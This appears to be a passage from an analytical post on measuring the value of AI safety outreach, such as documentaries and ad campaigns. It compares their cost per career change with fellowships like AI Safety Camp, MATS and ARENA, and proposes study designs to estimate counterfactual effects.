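The surge did not make AI the main issue for many voters. NBC's 3% for data centers is from the following month, and Cygnal's 1% for AI is from after the election. Without an earlier poll using the same wording, we can't tell whether those figures had risen. According to Reason, the 3% is a real increase, since practically nobody would have named data centers in 2024. But a voter who follows a story about extinction with great interest in September may still vote in November based on grocery prices.

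People who were already involved did more. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban, the British parliamentarians' request for one and PauseAI's emergency protest all came in the same month, though some of that would have happened anyway. Still, an event seems more likely to lead to action where people have already done the groundwork.

Election spending also made AI more visible to voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), which reports that industry groups raised hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate. One of these groups, Leading the Future, may have drawn more attention to AI in Manhattan than any safety video did.

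Running a campaign in some cities and not in others can also separate its effect from that of events. Suppose a group advertises in five cities but not in five similar ones, and each set produces 100 newsletter sign-ups in August. In September, after a resignation makes the news, the advertised cities produce 400 and the others produce 300. The increase of 200 in the other cities is the effect of the news, so the campaign accounts for only 100 of the 300 extra sign-ups in the advertised ones. Without the other cities for comparison, the group might attribute all 300 to the campaign. MIRI's outdoor advertisements in New York could be evaluated this way, by comparing New York with other large cities.

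The 100 would depend on the news as well as the advertisements, because the same poster may do more in a month when AI risk is on the front page. Funders can't control when someone resigns, but they can pay for organizers who will be ready to answer the people who volunteer as a result.

### Leicht and McCoy on a popular movement

The commentator Anton Leicht thinks AI safety groups would be making a mistake if they tried to build a popular movement. He fears that a broad coalition would drop extinction risk from its demands, since most members would have joined for other reasons. He also fears that it would use up the credibility the field's experts have with officials, who may see an expert appearing beside people protesting about electricity bills as just another campaigner.

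Alex McCoy of Humans First replies that Congress listens to organized constituencies, so experts who stay out of the coalition will leave other groups to shape the law.

The election gives some support to Leicht's first fear. Voters showed they would reject data centers, and candidates campaigned on bills, jobs and corruption. PauseAI Australia has the same problem on a small scale with its newcomers.

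But a coalition that never mentions extinction might still slow AI down. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. Training powerful models takes enormous computing power, so a delay of that size could matter to people worried about superintelligence. The moratoria could also just move construction abroad. A ban in one Ohio township doesn't affect what a company trains elsewhere or require anyone to test a model.

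There is less evidence for the fear about credibility, and what exists suggests that the damage comes from money rather than popular movements. In New York, Public First's spending led the winning candidate to group the safety side with its opponents as big AI companies trying to choose a member of Congress. The campaign had followed the advice to work through well-funded professionals, and Anthropic's money, not a popular movement, made it easy to attack.

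McCoy has the better evidence on whether politicians respond to organized voters. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years, after objections from state officials of both parties and child safety groups. In the 2026 campaign, congressional Republicans made a late attempt to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have kept households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The attempt failed, and the bill's sponsor, Jon Husted, lost his seat to Sherrod Brown. These examples show that Congress responds to constituencies concerned about states' rights, children and electricity bills, but not that it will respond to one worried about extinction, which hardly exists yet.

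The newly elected members of Congress take their seats in January 2027, so they have not yet had a chance to pass any laws. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of that year that goes further than the existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He expects the bill to set tough safety standards and require testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that Democrats will have less need to compromise and that members will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs.

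Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass a bill regulating AI. By Hashim's count on the morning after the election, they would have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republican senators would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill, but admits that nothing about him is certain.

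The text of the first big AI bill in 2027 will be better evidence about the dispute than the election was. If the bill deals only with electricity prices, jobs and where companies may build, Leicht will have been right that a broad coalition drops the issue of extinction. Mandatory testing of the most powerful models would support McCoy's view if the members who vote for it cite pressure from voters as a reason. If they cite expert briefings instead, the credit would go to the private access Leicht wants to protect.

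## Putting all the results into one account

A video might bring in a researcher, two policy advisers, some donations and a few thousand letters to legislators. To decide whether that was worth the money, a funder has to express all of it in one unit, and dollars are the simplest. The account is then a sum over the kinds of result:

Net value = Σ (number × counterfactual share × value of each) − costs − harms

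- The number is how many results of one kind people trace to the outreach, such as new hires who name the video.
- The counterfactual share is the fraction of those that would not have happened without it.
- The value of each is the most the funder would pay for one more. If a fellowship can produce the same result and has room to grow, the fellowship's price is the ceiling.
- Costs include staff time, and harms include those that fall on other people.

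A funder who counts only research hires is using the same formula with every other value set to zero.

No one's list of outreach results includes people who stay in their jobs but do them differently. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day course for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals, most of them new to AI safety. The organizers wanted this kind of change, such as tighter contracts with AI suppliers. A company lawyer who tightens contracts after watching a documentary is not a hire, a donor or an organizer, so an evaluator has to count such people separately.

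### How many careers pay for a documentary

The first AI in Context documentary cost about $160,000 and had 8.9 million views by December 2025. Suppose a targeted program spends $20,000 for each career change it causes. The documentary matches that program if it causes eight career changes, or one for every 1.1 million views. If half of the people who credit the documentary for their career change would have entered the field anyway, 16 people have to credit it.

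The $20,000 is an assumption, and few programs publish a figure that could replace it. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 training programs and found one that had published its full cost per outcome. (The bootcamp organizer ML4Good published its own assessment, with a cost, in response.)

The most useful public estimate is for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin (2024) of the consultancy Arb Research looked up 101 people who had attended three of its camps. Twenty-one first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding those with earlier research experience in related fields leaves eight people (7.9%) who plausibly changed direction because of the camp. At a rate of 5 to 10%, with about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000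 to $300,000, each new researcher costs roughly $12,000 to $30,000, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000.

AI Safety Camp commissioned the work, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. Only 24 of 249 participants answered a survey, and four of them said the camp was pivotal. On a harsher reading, it was pivotal for nobody else, which gives a rate of 1.6% and a cost of $37,500 to $187,500 per researcher. At the top of that range, adding one researcher would justify the cost of the whole documentary.

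The table compares the camp with other programs. Several of the prices are calculated from published figures rather than stated by the programs.

| Program | Price of one career | What counts as one | Careers the documentary must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Impact Professionals, 2025 | at most about $3,100 | A career transition it supported, in any cause | at least 52 |
| BlueDot course, 2022 | about $9,000 | A graduate who would not otherwise be in the field | 18 |
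| 80,000 Hours headhunting | $10,000–25,000 | A known placement in which the search made a difference | 6–16 |
| AI Safety Camp | $12,000–30,000 | A new researcher | 5–13 |
| Long-Term Future Fund retraining grants | $53,000 | A year's grant, if every grant creates a researcher | 3 |
| Talos | about $80,000 | A fellow in a relevant job, with or without Talos | 2 |

High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers, reports $2.5 million of impact in 2025, 16.2 times its costs. That implies costs of about $154,000 for more than 50 career transitions and about 70 pledges to donate. The headhunting figure is based on 491 searches by 80,000 Hours, which led to about 24 known placements. At two to five hours a search, each placement took 40 to 100 hours, priced here at the $244 an hour that 80,000 Hours used for its video staff. Automation has since cut the human work to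 as little as five minutes a search, so the true figure is probably lower.

The prices differ by a factor of more than 25, largely because the programs count different things. An evaluator should count everyone who names the documentary and now has a relevant job when comparing it with Talos, but only the people the documentary added when comparing it with BlueDot.

### Fellowships have the same gap in their evidence

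None of the 17 programs in the audit had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. The programs that discuss what participants would have done otherwise rely on what participants tell them. A funder who doubts that a video caused a career change has the same reason to doubt that a fellowship did.

Placement counts can greatly overstate a program's effect. When the summer 2026 run of ARENA, a five-week technical program in London, ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. All six had received their offers before the program began. ARENA discloses this, but a funder who saw only "six placements" would credit the program with jobs it did not cause.

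Alumni surveys have a different weakness, in that they can overstate a program's effect. Thirty percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters thinks people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis that includes a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, cautions that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful and that the credit they gave MATS was subjective. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the program mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster. That is valuable, but an account should then credit MATS with the months saved rather than with whole careers.

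If more fellows would have found similar jobs anyway than it seems, each career the fellowships add costs more, and a video can match their cost per career by adding fewer. For example, if half of Talos's placed fellows would have found similar jobs without it, its cost per added career doubles to about $160,000, and the documentary has to add one career rather than two to match it.

### Eight people among 8.9 million views

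Even if every view came from a different person, a survey of 10,000 viewers would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the eight people whose careers justify the cost of the documentary. An evaluator would need more than three million responses to expect to find three of those people.

Those eight people are much easier to find among new employees. The 2025 count implies the field grew by about 230 people a year after 2022. If the eight found jobs over two years, they would be about one in 60 of the new employees. An evaluator who contacted all the new employees could phone each of the eight.

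Amplify, which runs advertising for groups that build up effective altruism and AI safety, reports that two people who came to an introductory course through social media advertisements later became paid staff at AIS Hungary. It published this in an appeal for donations, which doesn't show whether the two would have found the course without the advertisements.

The account also has to be updated for years, because results can take that long to appear. An 80,000 Hours staff member, commenting on *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*, gave this delay as one reason for not spending more on digital marketing. Some expected career changes also never happen. High Impact Professionals removed a few such transitions from its totals, and anyone evaluating a video should do the same.

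### Three versions of the same video

The next table compares possible results of a $160,000 video. It values each added researcher at $30,000, the higher of AI Safety Camp's two middle estimates, and each added policy or operations staff member at $80,000, the Talos price. No program has published a price for an operations hire alone. The numbers of staff are invented.

| | Many researchers | Mixed staff | Few staff |
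|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who name the video | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Policy and operations staff who name it | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Counterfactual share | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Value of added researchers | $180,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Value of added policy and operations staff | $160,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Net value, counting researchers only | +$20,000 | −$100,000 | −$145,000 |
| Net value, counting all staff | +$180,000 | +$60,000 | −$105,000 |

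When there are many researchers and the counterfactual share is at least 44%, a funder who counts only research hires makes the right decision but underestimates how good it was.

With mixed staff, counting the other hires turns a loss of $100,000 into a gain of $60,000, so whether the video gets funded again depends on the measure used. But the gain disappears if the counterfactual share is below 36%, or if a policy hire is worth no more than a researcher.

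If the video brings in few staff, it needs political results worth $105,000. One way to value those results is by what ControlAI spent to get them. Its staff won nearly 30 politicians' signatures per staff-year, or about $3,300 per signature if a staff-year costs $100,000. At that rate, the video would have to produce 32 signatures. ControlAI got one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails sent to British politicians, so the video would need to generate between 32,000 and 64,000 emails. One video is unlikely to do that, since it amounts to a sixth to a third of all the messages ControlAI's public campaign has generated in two countries.

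The result is very different if the funder values a law instead. For a funder who would pay $100 million for a strong AI safety law, the video is worth funding if it raises the chance of one by about a tenth of a percentage point. A rise of a hundredth of a point is worth $10,000, which is too little to justify the video. A full point is worth $1 million, so the hires in the table would barely affect the result. Nobody can measure differences that small in the chance of a single law, and the effect could also be negative if the publicity makes AI safety a partisan issue.

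Hernandez thinks political will and market incentives are now the bottleneck. That is a reason to value a law more highly, but it doesn't make the video's effect on the law easier to estimate. An honest account would give the total for staff and then state how large a political effect the video needs to break even. Readers could then judge whether an effect of that size is believable, which is harder when it is included in a total.

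### How outreach gets too much credit

Adding the missing results corrects one error and makes several others easier.

If a viewer joins a campaign group, pays $120 a year in dues and writes to her legislator, an account can include all three results as long as the value given to each covers only that act. Valuing a member at, say, $500 because members pay dues and write letters, and then adding her dues and letters, would count them twice. One result can also reduce the value of another. A banker who pledges 10% of her salary and then leaves banking for a nonprofit will give much less than first expected.

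Organizations that help pass the same law can easily double count its value. Suppose a law worth $10 million needed both one organization's letter-writing campaign and another's private briefings to pass. Each organization can truthfully claim a counterfactual effect of $10 million, so together they claim $20 million. If either effort would have been enough alone, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, although the law is still worth $10 million. A method devised by the economist Lloyd Shapley avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. It gives each organization $5 million in both cases.

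The divided figure is right for adding up what a whole field has achieved. More than 100 organizations backed the campaign that preceded Britain's Climate Change Act, and a funder who added up each one's claim to the Act could easily count it dozens of times. But the divided figure can mislead a funder deciding what to do next. The letters are worth the full $10 million if the briefings are already paid for and the law will fail without letters, but they are worth nothing if the briefings are enough.

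Averages can also exaggerate the value of outreach. Suppose ten people say a video brought them into the field. One is worth $1 million to the field but had a 10% chance of staying out of it without the video. The other nine are worth $30,000 each and had a 60% chance of staying out. Multiplying each person's value by that chance and adding the results gives $262,000. Multiplying ten people by the average chance (55%) and the average value ($127,000) gives almost $700,000. Thomas-Walters made a similar point about fellowships, where the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a job in the field anyway.

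Harms are easy to leave out because other people bear most of them. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* argues that someone who cares a great deal about direct impact can reasonably attempt a career change that will probably fail, but that the number of attempts that is best for individuals may not be best for the field. Suppose that for each of the documentary's eight successful career changers, ten others try and fail, and each loses 200 hours worth $50 an hour. Their lost time would be worth $800,000, five times the cost of the documentary. Lost time should be deducted from the value of fellowships too, since 571 people applied to the ARENA program and 26 completed it. Holton and Yagudin also leave out such losses in their estimate for AI Safety Camp, because they assume that the camp does no harm to participants or the field.

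Finally, the next video may add fewer careers per dollar than the last. AI in Context's second documentary cost $174,000 and had 2.7 million views. If both videos added one career per 1.1 million views, the second added 2.4 careers at about $72,000 each, compared with $20,000 each for the first. A funder who approved the second video based on the first one's average cost per career would have paid more than three times what they expected for each career.

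Targeted programs also have limits. MATS relies on unpaid mentors, who are scarce, so doubling its funding would not double its output. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, TARA's report on a part-time course for people who can't leave their jobs or families, cites the first documentary's audience to argue for more training places. More places would also make the next video more valuable.

### Designs that would measure the effect

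There is little good evidence to borrow from other causes. A staff member at Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, wrote in reply to Messinger that some funders want more animal welfare documentaries based on intuition and personal experience, without clear evidence that they help animals cost-effectively. A few study designs could produce better evidence for AI safety, but so few people enter careers in the field that most of these designs can only measure earlier steps.

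#### Advertising in randomly chosen places

A funder could promote a documentary in a random half of America's roughly 210 television markets and compare the two halves, as the Texas researchers did with campaign advertising. Suppose 120 Americans enter the field in a year, about 60 from each half. Chance alone will often produce a gap of 20, so the test would not reveal eight extra careers. The campaign would have to add about 30 for the test to detect its effect reliably.

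Newsletter sign-ups are common enough to show an effect. If each half of the cities normally produces 5,000, an extra 300 or so in one half would be detectable, though differences between cities would raise that threshold somewhat. The funder could then follow the extra subscribers for several years.

Online advertising makes large comparisons easy, but it also makes it tempting to stop measuring at the first click. EAMT's *Marketing messages trial for GWWC giving guide campaign* reports four trials of messages, videos and audiences for a guide to charitable giving, with 682,577 Facebook impressions. EAMT measured email addresses and link clicks per dollar, which can show which advertisement to run. But if impressions led to careers at the same rate as views do in the break-even example, all the impressions together would have produced fewer than one career.

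#### Staggered releases

A video goes online everywhere at once, but its makers can randomize the order in which places get dubbed versions or cinema screenings. Places that get the video later then serve as a comparison for those that get it sooner.

Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American media outlets to write about chosen policy subjects, and randomly picked which of two weeks the stories would run in. Discussion of those subjects on Twitter rose by about a fifth on the first day, which they could measure because there are so many posts. But a documentary dubbed into ten languages gives an evaluator only ten releases to compare. If an AI safety course normally gets 20 applications a month in one language, chance can easily move that number up or down by nine, and news of a resignation can move it further.

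#### Half of a mailing list

80,000 Hours announced its first documentary to about 500,000 newsletter subscribers. It could send the next announcement to a random half of them, at almost no cost, and check which subscribers later apply for courses, career advice or jobs.

Suppose the email persuades 10,000 extra people to watch. At one career change per 1.1 million views, they would produce about a hundredth of a career change, and only about one even if subscribers were 100 times more likely than other viewers to change jobs. Course applications are a better outcome to measure. If 200 people in each half normally apply within six months, the test could reliably detect about 56 extra applications, or one for every 180 extra viewers. The test would measure the effect on people who already know 80,000 Hours, so it could miss most of a documentary's effect on people who don't. Holding back half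 of the emails might also slow the video's early growth in views.

#### People who just missed a place

To compare a video with a fellowship, a funder also needs to know the fellowship's counterfactual share. Thomas-Walters proposes checking whether applicants just above the cutoff are more likely than those just below it to be working full time on AI safety 18 months later. Programs already have applicants' scores, and job histories are largely public, though a program needs consent or another legal basis to reuse application data.

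The comparison works if people near the line are about equally able. The audit cites a senior researcher's later ratings of 60 junior researchers, in which two of the strongest had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average". Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt made this comparison for Dutch grants for young scientists. Scientists just above the line received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it.

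An ARENA class of 26 has too few people near the admissions cutoff to compare, so several programs would have to pool their records. One person who selects applicants for ML4Good also objected that a bootcamp exists mainly for its best three participants, and that this method never compares those three with anyone.

A lottery among strong applicants would include them. If 60% of those who got in and 40% of those who didn't were later working in the field, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% would take nearly 400 per group. Kidd objects that mentors insist on choosing their own fellows and that the field can't spare a cohort while it waits 6 to 18 months for results. His objection doesn't apply to comparing near misses, because that doesn't change who gets a place.

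#### The same questions at every employer

Employers could get the numbers for the first part of the formula if they all asked new staff how they came to the field and pooled the answers. Kairos is building a database of program participants and job applicants, with their consent, that could store those answers. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project on clearer standards for tracking outcomes.

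The answers would still not show who would otherwise have filled the job. Thomas-Walters suggests asking the hiring manager, at the time of the hire, who the other finalists were and what the organization would have done if this candidate had not applied.
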